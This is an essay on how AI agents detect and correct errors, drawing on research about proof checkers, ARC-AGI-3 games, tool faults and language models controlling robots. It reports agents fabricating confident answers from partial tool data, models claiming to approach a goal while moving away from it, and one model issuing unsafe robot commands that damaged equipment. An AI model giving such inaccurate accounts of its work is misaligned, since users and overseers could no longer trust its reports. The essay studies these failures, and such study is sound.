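The models in these experiments learned to correct themselves from text that contained corrections, or from their own failed and successful attempts, which a program scored. Practice on failures can therefore teach much of this skill without a body, at least in maths and code, where a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded.

Reflection has a limit that no amount of such training removes. Let W be a fact about the world, X everything the model has received in training and in its current task, and Z the thoughts it writes while reflecting. The model produces Z from X, perhaps with some randomness that has nothing to do with W, so

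P(W | X, Z) = P(W | X).

The thoughts add no evidence about W and can only help the model work out what X already implies. This can still help a lot, because models often fail to use information they already have. But if a robot's camera can't see inside a particular cup, and nothing else the model has received establishes whether that cup is full, more thinking can't establish it either.

Thinking can still reveal that a fact is missing and suggest how to get it. But a coding agent that notices it guessed a name has to open the settings file to check the name, just as GPT-5.1 had to back the robot away from the toy penguin to see whether the toy had fallen.

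## Can software tools supply the correction a body would give?

A coding agent can get outside information without a body by opening a settings file. Proof checkers, tests, error messages and users also provide external feedback that isn't physical. The more reliably agents correct their errors with such feedback, the less they need a body to do it.

### Proofs and programs

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed rules from definitions and earlier results. When a step fails, the error message shows where it failed and usually what remains to be proved there, which helps the agent find the cause. The agent can revise and resubmit any number of times, and a wrong attempt does no damage.

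In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with versions for Lean, a proof checker (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Much AI mathematics still lacks such a check. OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts in October, and about 45% of them included code for a proof checker (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error, and Lean rejects any step that depends on a wrong sign.

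Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, so somebody still has to read the statement. Tests leave more room for error because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. For example, a function that returned 108 for every invoice would pass a test that expects 108 for one of them.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report on a benchmark, argues that reasoning models can automate work in any domain they know enough about, provided the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics and programming provide such feedback unusually well, so they show software feedback at its best. An agent that queries an ordinary database or talks to a customer gets much less help.

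### Learning the rules of a game by playing it

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests agents on games whose rules they have to discover. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what these actions do or what counts as winning, so the agent has to work out both by acting and watching what changes.

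The score measures how much experience the agent needs. If a typical person who completes a level takes h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

If a person takes 10 actions and an agent takes 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. Thinking and calculating don't count as actions. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed.

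When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-6 Astra later scored far higher, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports very different scores for two harnesses (the software that connects the model to the game).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
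| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and condenses long conversations instead of dropping them. The games and their responses are the same with both. A model that works out what a key does but leaves it out of its notes may have to discover it again, so how much an agent learns from feedback depends partly on what it can remember. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 97%.

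With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even once it could solve the games.

In a further test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to plan its route and another, sync_state.py, to check its predictions against what it observed. Pezzulo and colleagues describe this comparison in animals, but Astra has no body and set it up itself.

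This is strong evidence that an agent doesn't need to move a body to learn how its actions change what it perceives. But the games are deterministic and nothing changes while the agent thinks, so they leave out much of what makes physical action difficult. ARC Prize itself cautions that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

The form of the feedback may matter too. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. When the model received the screen as a table of 4,096 numbers, it used up 200 to 300 actions, repeatedly ran into walls and failed. With a picture of the screen it needed 12 to 24 actions, and when it could also write code it needed six, compared with about ten for a person. Banwait concludes that perception is the main bottleneck, but ran each version only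 once. The foundation instead concluded that perception was not what held models back, after finding that a specially engineered harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Both results fit the view that a model can receive all the information it needs in a form it can't readily use.

### Good advice that models don't take

Models may fail to use feedback even when it explains their mistake in plain English. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model attempt a problem and a second model comment on each wrong answer. The second model had the correct answer, and the full solution where available, but a filter kept it from giving the answer away. The first model could try again for up to ten rounds.

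Explanations helped much more than just saying the answer was wrong. On a competition maths test, they raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy by 26.7 points, to 73.3%. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the good feedback it received. On the maths test, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below that level. Another model reviewed the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved, and classified most of the failures (63% to 100%, depending on the test) as failures to use clear, accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out, although trying each option in turn would have worked.

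Jiang and colleagues found no sign that overconfidence, familiar subject matter or solution length explained the models' resistance to feedback. Models' tendency to copy errors in their transcripts may be part of the cause, since the prompt contained all the model's earlier wrong answers. Discarding answers the model had already tried improved the results, which fits this explanation, but they still fell short of the target. The models date from early 2025, and stronger ones may well resist feedback less.

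Where an error message appears in the conversation can also change what a model does next. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The right response to a temporary failure, such as a dropped connection, was to repeat the call, but five of the first six models did so at most 37% of the time. When the researchers removed the failed call from the transcript and restated the error in a note in the user's message, the same five models nearly always responded correctly.

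Replacing the failed call with a note had a serious side effect on Llama models. When permission was missing and no retry could help, Llama-3.3-70B stopped and told the user in 95% of cases if the error stayed where the tool had put it, but in only 2% if the note replaced the failed call. Keeping the failed call and adding the same note in a new user message after it raised the rate to 100%. A person who burns a hand on a pan responds to the pain without needing it in a particular format. Language models, however, have learned different habits for different parts of a conversation, and those habits can outweigh what a message says.

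### Failures without an error message

All the feedback so far at least made it clear that something was wrong. Kraishan (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't by planting faults in agents' tools in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. Six models, three of them reasoning models, made a total of 1,920 attempts at 24 tasks involving simulated services such as a file system, a trading interface and travel booking. In most attempts, one tool call went wrong in one of four ways: it timed out, the tool had disappeared, a parameter had a new name, or the call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list that lacked an item.

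Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of attempts when the tool returned an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. This last figure matters, because some of the apparent detections must be false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. If false alarms are equally likely with and without a fault, and d is the share of faults that agents really recognise, then

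observed rate = d + (1 − d) × 0.268.

On that assumption, the agents recognised about 88% of the explicit failures but only 44% of the silent ones.

The three explicit faults call for different responses, yet agents noticed all three at nearly the same rate. This suggests that they were reacting to the error message itself. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to know what the value should be, for example that a car can't hold more fuel than its tank. Telling two of the models to check the result of every call made no measurable difference.

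The silent faults had little effect on what the agents did to the simulated services. Attempts with a corrupted value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task. But as Kraishan points out, an agent that only reads a wrong value changes nothing in the system and passes the value on to the user.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examined the final answers of agents that worked with real files and databases, where nine types of fault could occur. In 2,100 runs with a fault, the four models answered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases. In another 6% to 26%, they confidently stated something wrong or unsupported, and in the rest they reported failure or gave no result. The type of fault affected these shares more than the choice of model did.

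| What went wrong | Correct answer | Fabricated answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returned only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Tool returned malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Tool timed out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Tool denied permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Denied permissions were the hardest fault for agents to work around, but they seldom led to false answers. To check whether the content of the tool's reply explained this, the researchers kept the point of failure fixed and changed only the reply. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal.

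The two studies seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. In Kraishan's, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when the researchers stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning. But Kraishan compared separately trained models and counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, so the count would miss any fault that a reasoning model noticed silently. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning and graded their answers, which makes their result better evidence that reasoning helps. Agents that reasoned still made many errors, however. DeepSeek-V4, for example, fabricated an answer in 27.2% of its runs with partial data, even with reasoning.

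Neither study tested any of the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates are probably too pessimistic for those models. The difference between explicit and silent failures is more likely to last, because a silent failure gives even a capable model less information.

### Half a table, step by step

In one of these runs, an agent had to add up a company's revenue. The correct total was $48,750, but the agent reported $32,000 because a truncated read returned only half the rows. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent correctly added up the rows it received.

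Suppose a database tool returns only 20 of a table's 40 rows. The agent can detect the error only if the reply contradicts something it expects, and 20 rows look like a complete table to an agent that doesn't know how many there should be. Asking the database to count the rows would reveal the error, but the agent has no reason to do that unless it already suspects a problem.

To find the cause, the agent has to rule out harmless explanations. Its query might have selected only one year's sales, or the other 20 rows might be duplicates. The agent can compare the conditions in its two queries and look up a row missing from the first reply to establish that the read was cut short.

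In this experiment, a second read of the table would also have been incomplete because the fault persisted, and the agent could have mistaken the matching result for confirmation. The agent needs a different method, such as asking the database to calculate the total. The database would return the total in a single row, which this particular fault couldn't shorten.

To check the repair, the agent needs a source that the fault didn't affect. If it added up its 20 rows again, it would get the same $32,000. It should instead confirm that the new total covers 40 rows.

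Kaynar and colleagues tried to automate some of this with a monitor that compared final answers with the tools' output and sent doubtful ones back for revision. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the data was partial. If a tool returns only half the rows, an answer based on them still matches the output that the monitor checks. A prompt telling agents never to invent values didn't help with partial data, because an agent that hasn't detected the missing rows won't treat its answer as invented.

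A person carrying the receipts to the office in a box might have noticed that the box was light, but only if they knew how heavy a full box was. Similarly, the agent needed to know how many rows to expect.

### Working out what is possible

An agent can avoid some errors by first checking whether an action can work. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in text-only simulated rooms. The instructions left out facts that determined what the agent could do. For instance, an agent might have to fetch a cloth before wiping a table, or ask a second agent to help with something heavy.

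Good models completed most of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 95.3% of tasks with direct instructions, 89.9% of those that required finding a tool, and 91.0% of those where it had to infer that one agent wasn't enough. It did worse when it had to compare properties, such as finding the heaviest box (55.7%), and when a task combined tools with teamwork (53.0%). The text gave the objects' weights, so a model that chose the wrong box already had the information that lifting would have provided.

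Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, failed to act on feedback when it had to move a 100 kg machine using two agents that could each carry 9 kg. One agent tried to lift the machine alone and received a message that gave both weights. It tried again alone, got the same message, and soon afterwards declared the task finished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the two agents lift the machine together on its first attempt.

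That success also shows the limits of this kind of evidence. The simulation apparently let any two agents carry anything too heavy for one, so the correct answer depended on a rule of the game. Two real robots that can each carry 9 kg could not lift 100 kg together, and an agent that reasoned about real weights would have correctly concluded that the job was impossible.

Wang and colleagues also trained a very small model on successful runs by a larger one. Its success rate rose from 0.6% to 76.3% on direct instructions, but only from 1.5% to 5.5% on tasks where it had to recognise that it needed help. This resembles the racing game, where a learner that copied clean laps never learned to recover. Giving models a complete description of the environment had mixed effects. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate rose from 56.4% to 84.0% at finding tools but fell from 65.4% to 42.5% at recognising the need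 for help, probably because the relevant weight was harder to pick out among the other facts.

### What users notice

For many tasks no test exists, and the best available signal is a user saying that something is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them, with or without a simulated user's comment. One type of error removed an essential detail, as in the paper's example of a command that should delete only inactive accounts but instead deletes every account.

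Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the planted errors without a comment from a simulated user and 95.6% with one. The smaller Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% to 77.9%. The simulated users knew exactly what the error was, which real users often don't. In real conversations, comments raised the rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These last figures are less reliable, because the model that scored the fixes agreed with a human checker only slightly more often than chance would predict.

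Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick the better of the two revised answers in real conversations where only the answer based on the user's comment had fixed the problem. For Gemini 3 Flash's answers, the judge preferred the fixed one only 34% of the time. A developer who relied on that judge might conclude that users' comments were useless. With the planted errors, a model also judged answers less accurately when it couldn't have fixed the error without help. A second model may therefore be a poor replacement for an outside signal, since it can miss the same things as the first.

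### Does it matter whether the signal is physical?

These experiments all ran in software but varied many properties of the feedback signal. Agents were much better at detecting failures when an error message reported them than when they had to notice the failures themselves. They repaired more mistakes when the feedback explained them than when it only marked them wrong. Results also depended on what the agent could remember and where a message appeared. Any of these properties could also determine whether feedback from a robot's sensors is useful. For example, a pressure sensor stuck at a normal reading would, like the truncated table, give the agent no sign of an error.

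The timing of feedback matters most when an action can't be undone. *ACCORD (2026)* describes a system that checks every action that would change something, such as a request to delete a record, against the state of the environment before letting it through. If the check fails, the agent receives facts from the environment rather than a second model's opinion. Physical feedback, however clear, often comes too late to prevent an irreversible mistake, as when a cup shatters.

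None of the experiments compared a physical signal with a software signal that carried the same information, so they can't rule out that a physical signal has some extra value, but they give no reason to expect it. Physical contact does provide information that nobody has entered into a computer. If a box is labeled 9 kg but weighs 30 kg, every database that copied the label will be wrong too, and an agent that checks only databases won't find the error. Lifting the box would reveal it, but so would a scale that the agent could read over a network. To check a fact like this, the agent needs a sensor in the right place, but the sensor doesn't have to be part of a body. A box that starts to slip while a robot is carrying it is a harder case, because the robot has to use the signal within a fraction of a second.

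## How well do language models correct themselves when they control robots?

A language model that controls a robot gets physical feedback as it works, even if its training included none. If it recovers from missed grasps and wrong turns, it presumably learned how from text, images and software. If it doesn't, the cause may be a lack of physical practice, but the model may also have misread a picture, lost track of its last attempt or replied too late.

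In early systems, a language model planned the task and other software controlled the robot's movements. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2022) used a language model to plan tasks for robots at a tabletop and in a real kitchen. The model chose from skills the robot already had. As the robot worked, the model received text that reported whether a step had succeeded, described the scene or passed on a person's reply. This feedback significantly improved how well the system completed instructions, without further training. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) credits *Inner Monologue* with introducing feedback loops that let a robot replan after a failure. However, the model didn't have to detect failures itself, because a success detector or a person could report them.

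### From choosing steps to choosing movements

By 2026, general-purpose models could also choose the robot's movements, with very uneven results. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers with four control interfaces. Under direct control, the model set forces or arm movements one step at a time. Under code control, it wrote a Python program that turned sensor readings into actions. Under policy control, it gave commands such as a walking speed to a trained network that moved the joints. Under the fourth, it designed a reinforcement-learning run and then used the resulting policy.

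Scores depended as much on the interface and the robot's body as on the model. With direct control of a simulated arm, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and many models completed none. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. But when Mythos Preview steered a simulated four-legged robot using a trained walking policy, it scored up to 54 out of 100 on a set of eleven navigation tasks. The policy kept the robot balanced, so the model only had to navigate.

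OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was much better at direct control. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had it choose every movement of a simulated two-armed robot. After each movement, Astra received three camera images and a report of how far the hand was from its target. It completed 22.5% of 2,100 attempts at 42 tasks, more than any of the 40 trained robot policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% with the same software.

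Astra succeeded mainly at tasks that depended more on understanding than on accuracy. It completed 31% of attempts at open-ended tasks but only 4% of attempts at precision tasks. Huxiu's *Is OpenAI Itself the OpenAI of Robotics?* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports a similar difference with a real robot arm. Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

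### Adapting to a disturbance

A robot may succeed without making any mistakes to correct. To test whether Astra could correct mistakes, Zhang and colleagues took eight layouts of a picking-up task that it could already do and interfered with what Astra saw or how the robot moved. They didn't explain the change to Astra, which made one attempt at each layout under each condition.

| What the researchers changed | Successes out of 8 |
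|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Turned the images upside down | 8 |
| Mirrored the images left to right | 6 |
| Removed the head camera | 6 |
| Reversed the axes for movement commands | 4 |
| Shifted each movement by a random distance, about 10 cm on average | 3 |
| Left only the right wrist camera | 3 |

The mirrored images and reversed axes resemble the prisms that Held's volunteers wore, and Astra could adapt only during the attempt itself. In one successful run with reversed axes, it noted, citing the wrist camera's view, that it had mixed up forwards and backwards. In a run with random shifts, an early command put the hand far to the right of the object, and Astra kept correcting until it gripped the object.

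These runs show that Astra can change its commands after seeing their results, but not how much it understood about what had changed. Random shifts have no pattern to learn, and an agent that keeps trying will sometimes reach the right place. Reversing the axes also changed the position limits in the description of Astra's movement tool, which might have revealed the reversal.

Astra succeeded less often when it was first given a record of someone else's successful run in a different layout. In 340 matched attempts, it succeeded 22.9% of the time with no example, 17.9% with images and hand positions from such a run, and 12.9% with a text description of one. Astra may have copied positions that were right only for the other layout, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

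The researchers behind RoboColiseum, a platform that tests robot control in simulation, measured what one kind of feedback contributes. According to two Chinese news reports, Sina Tech's *Showdown at RoboColiseum* (2026) and Wallstreetcn's *Upset at RoboColiseum*, they ran Astra with the full control software and then with parts of it removed. One part was an explicit report of the difference between the movement Astra requested and the movement that followed. Another was the history of earlier steps, which they tested separately on four layouts of a task that involved putting blocks into a box.

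| Setup | Success | Average decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks, full software | 90% | 16.7 | 32.5 minutes |
| Ten tasks, no report of movement error | 80% | 35.6 | 58.3 minutes |
| Four block layouts, full software | 4 of 4 | 27.5 | 64.7 minutes |
| Four block layouts, no history | 2 of 4 | 66.5 | 131.8 minutes |

The software that reports movement error does the same subtraction that an animal's brain does with an efference copy. Without this report, Astra could still estimate the error from images and the robot's current position, but it needed about twice as many decisions. The difference in success is weak evidence because, with only ten tasks, it could be due to a single task. The increase in decisions is more convincing, and suggests that Astra can detect its own movement errors, but less efficiently than a few lines of software can.

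Frequent corrections can be a sign of frequent mistakes. In the kitchen tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but completed fewer tasks. Berman and colleagues attribute the extra touching and grasping to Opus making more mistakes, which it then had to adjust for.

### Misreading the picture

Some apparent failures to correct errors happen because the model can't see what is wrong. Berman and colleagues gave models a cursor they could move over the gripper camera's image to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten kitchen tasks, with five attempts at each, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Every other model also improved a good deal. The cursor didn't change what the model knew about moving an arm, so many of its failures must have come from not knowing exactly where things were.

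Depth maps, which colour each part of an image by how far away it is, made little difference, although they contain much the same information. The form of the information seems to matter, as it did with the grids of numbers in ARC-AGI-3. A text readout of the robot's heading also improved every model's navigation, whereas a depth map made the stronger models slightly worse at it.

The researchers also tried some models on a real four-legged robot. Its task was to find a table marked with a large blue X, about eight metres away, and walk up to it. Older models often missed the table, and sometimes moved away from it while reporting that they were getting nearer. These models had external feedback, because the camera kept supplying new pictures that contradicted their reports. Grok 4.1 Fast headed for the table's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped the robot.

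A visual aid can also introduce errors. Claude Opus 4.6 used a green cross in the centre of the image to notice that it was veering off course in a corridor, and corrected its heading. But on another run it concluded that a small bin was out of the way because the bin appeared to the left of the cross. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

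Longer reasoning rarely made up for what the models had missed. It had little effect in most of Berman and colleagues' tests, though Mythos Preview's navigation score ranged from 40 to 54 depending on the reasoning setting. Similarly, in *Humanity's First Exam*, more reasoning helped much less with pictures than with symbols.

Poor images affect even the newest models, some far more than others. When RoboColiseum added noise, covered part of the lens and dropped frames at random, Claude Opus 5.5's score for following instructions fell by about 20 points and GPT-6 Astra's by about 32. GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 95.5 to about 18, according to Sina Tech. Sol clearly understood the instructions, since it followed them almost perfectly when the images were intact.

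### Forgetting what has already failed

Without its history, Astra failed on two block layouts. In both, it picked up the block but got stuck trying to put it down, and Wallstreetcn reports that it repeated the same movement. An agent that can't remember a failed attempt has no reason to try something different, because the scene looks much as it did before.

Berman and colleagues removed most of the transcript during kitchen tasks but always kept the first ten turns and the most recent six or twelve. The models could therefore still see their latest failures, which may explain why only Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. Some models even improved. Together with the results above, this suggests that a model needs a record of its last few attempts but makes little use of earlier ones. Older steps may even hurt performance, as they did for the models that copied errors from their transcripts.

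Short-term memory is not enough for a robot that has to know where it is. Berman and colleagues asked several models to walk the real robot once around an office corridor using only its camera. None managed it with any of the software the researchers tried. Sometimes a model passed the opening to the next corridor without turning. Other times it wrongly concluded that it had already turned, and then turned again. Missing the opening is a perception error, but the second turn came from a false belief about what the robot had already done. A model with such a belief may misinterpret each new picture to fit it.

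### Learning from one attempt to the next

The best evidence that general training improves physical error correction comes from very simple tasks. Berman and colleagues had models balance a pendulum and play TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game in which the player keeps a ball in the air for as long as possible. They invented the game so that no model could have seen it in training. On average, newer Claude models did no better than older ones on their first attempts, and two older versions did very slightly better. The newer models did better than the older ones on later attempts, by revising their approach after seeing what had gone wrong. Mythos Preview was an exception, because many of its first attempts at the pendulum were already good.

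We would expect this if practice in software teaches a general habit of using results. It doesn't show how far the habit extends, because a pendulum has few moving parts and its sensor readings contain nearly all the information the model needs.

In another test, practice helped models steer a robot through one course but not a harder one. The model received a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write all of the robot's commands in advance. It had no camera and couldn't adjust on the way (open-loop control). Models generally struggled without practice but improved after a few trial runs, and Mythos Preview did well after only one. On a longer and more difficult course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, despite 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a particular sequence of commands without becoming general planners. The models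 may also have learned less from each failed run on the longer course. In a corridor with one corner, a model can tell from a failed run roughly how much to change the turn, but if the robot goes wrong early on a long course, the model learns nothing about the rest.

GPT-6 Astra had similar trouble learning to walk. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had it plan a simulated humanoid's posture and joint movements in detail, while a trained controller tried to follow the plan. Astra made five attempts at one obstacle course and kept written summaries of what had gone wrong. On the first attempt, the robot got 1.6 metres closer to the goal and fell. On the next three, it stayed upright but hardly advanced. On the fifth, it stayed upright for 30 seconds and got 2.6 metres closer, but was still 6.5 metres from the goal. With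 a specialised motion generator, the robot reached the goal in 13 seconds.

At first, Astra corrected the obvious error, falling over, by giving up most of the forward movement the task required. Its improvement on the fifth attempt is also hard to credit to its experience alone, because by then the researchers had given it a recording of a robot walking on another course.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lets models practice each task before testing them on it. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had models control physical robot arms in October and a simulated humanoid in November. The humanoid has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model gets five practice episodes at each of ten tasks and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and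 layout, and starts every scene with a copy of the same files.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Astra had practiced before these successes, so they aren't comparable with its first attempts in other tests. They show that a model can use text and code to carry successful methods from one scene to another, without any change to its weights.

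Five practice episodes and a file of notes were far too little for some tasks. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine, and the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. It is easy to write down which piano key plays which note, but probably much harder to describe how a limp shirt behaves in a three-fingered hand, just as it was hard to describe the cook's finger movements for the sauce.

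### Too slow to catch a fall

Berman and colleagues estimate that a model would have to make about 83 decisions a second to keep a legged robot balanced in real time. Without written reasoning, current models make 0.2 to 0.4 a second.

A rough calculation shows why such a model can't balance anything. Picture a metre-long pole with its weight at the top and its foot on the ground. If it starts at rest with a small lean θ₀, its lean after t seconds is about

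θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/0.32),

where 0.32 seconds is the square root of the pole's length divided by the acceleration due to gravity. At 83 decisions a second, the lean grows by less than a tenth of one percent between decisions, so a small push can reverse it. Left alone, a lean of one degree grows to about 45 degrees in a second and a half. A model that takes 2.5 seconds to reply would be responding to a pole that is already on the floor.

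Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while a model decided how to move a legged robot's joints or play one of the simple games. The Galbot Team did the same for walking. Astra's last attempt lasted 30 seconds in simulation but took 250 calls averaging 40 seconds each, more than two and a half hours of waiting. These results show whether a model can find a suitable correction, but not whether it can do so in time. Huxiu reports that when Astra directly controlled a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, the run lasted only five seconds because the model was too slow.

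Berman and colleagues let the simulation run on in their kitchen tasks because an arm fixed to a table can wait. Slowness therefore can't be the main reason the models did poorly there. But it does matter when objects move by themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra reached for an item on a conveyor belt and missed because the item had moved.

A model can partly avoid the limit by leaving fast corrections to a program. Three Claude models wrote Python controllers that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. Each controller corrected the robot's lean many times a second, and the model could revise the controller between attempts. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra could direct a real humanoid in much the same way, while a fast controller handled the robot's balance and steps. This arrangement works less well for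 events that need both speed and understanding. A fast program can tighten the grip when a box slips, but if tightening would crush the box, the model has to have planned for that in advance because it is too slow to react.

Researchers disagree about whether the limit will last. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Based on Berman and colleagues' figures, models would need to be 200 to 400 times faster than today's to balance a legged robot directly. This gap is in computing speed and doesn't depend on whether a model has ever had a body.

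### Noticing a problem without solving it

The remaining failures bear most directly on error correction, because the model failed at checking the result. The Galbot Team had Astra follow written directions along 100 routes in simulated buildings, using a single forward camera. It completed 85. In the other 15, it stopped more than three metres from the goal with moves left, apparently because it mistook its position for the goal. Stopping too early was also the most common failure on Berman and colleagues' real robot, which had to get within a metre of the table.

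At other times, a model detects an error but can't correct it. The Galbot Team found that visual feedback let Astra detect some of its errors in household tasks, but detecting an error did not ensure that Astra could correct it. The gap between detection and correction is clearest in a test where a simulated hand had to keep turning a block at a set speed. Astra held the block to the end of all five runs, but it turned the block too slowly and was on target only 4.4% of the time. A policy trained by reinforcement learning for that task was on target 63.5% of the time. Some fingers have to let go and move while others hold on to keep the block turning, but Astra hardly changed its grip.

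This looks like a lack of the practised skill that embodiment theorists say comes from moving. The trained policy acted more often than Astra, but speed of thought doesn't fully explain the difference. Although the trained policy had also never had a body outside a simulator, it had practised that particular movement a great deal. The result therefore supports the need for relevant practice more than the need for a body.

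Recovering from a visible slip and finding a new plan also seem to be separate abilities. Berman and colleagues tested whether models could notice from the camera that a turn was incomplete and finish it, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6. But when the model had to find a way round invisible walls that blocked the direct path to a goal, Opus 4.7's score fell from 15% to 3%. An agent that bumps into an invisible wall can learn that its plan has failed, but it has to work out the shape of the obstacle from several such failures.

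Errors are harder to correct on real robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* finds that on hardware, Astra can no longer easily raise its success rate by taking extra steps, because of safety, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time. Zhang and colleagues abandoned their planned tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. They had the impression that Astra understood the tasks better than it carried them out.

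### How much credit belongs to the model?

All of these systems relied on helper software. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a solver turned Astra's target positions into joint movements. The prompt described each task and how the benchmark scored it, and included advice to use an idle wrist camera to inspect the work area. Astra was following this advice when it moved a camera to see past a tube that blocked its view, so this isn't evidence that it would have done so without being told. GPT-5.5 had the same help and almost always failed, so the help can't explain the difference between the two models. But it could explain part of Astra's lead over the trained policies, which didn't get the written descriptions.

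The rankings also depend on the mix of tasks. On RoboColiseum, two specialised policies finished narrowly ahead of every language model overall. On general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, the four language models scored between 39 and 47 out of 100, compared with 63 to 66 for the specialised policies. But Astra lifted a pot steadily with two hands once the researchers told it how to grasp the handles, so evidently it could make the movements but had failed to work out the right grip.

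By late November 2026, language models held the top two places in an index of robot controllers kept by Playground, a robot-evaluation company. They were still unreliable on hard tasks with real robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark, and that each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in model use.

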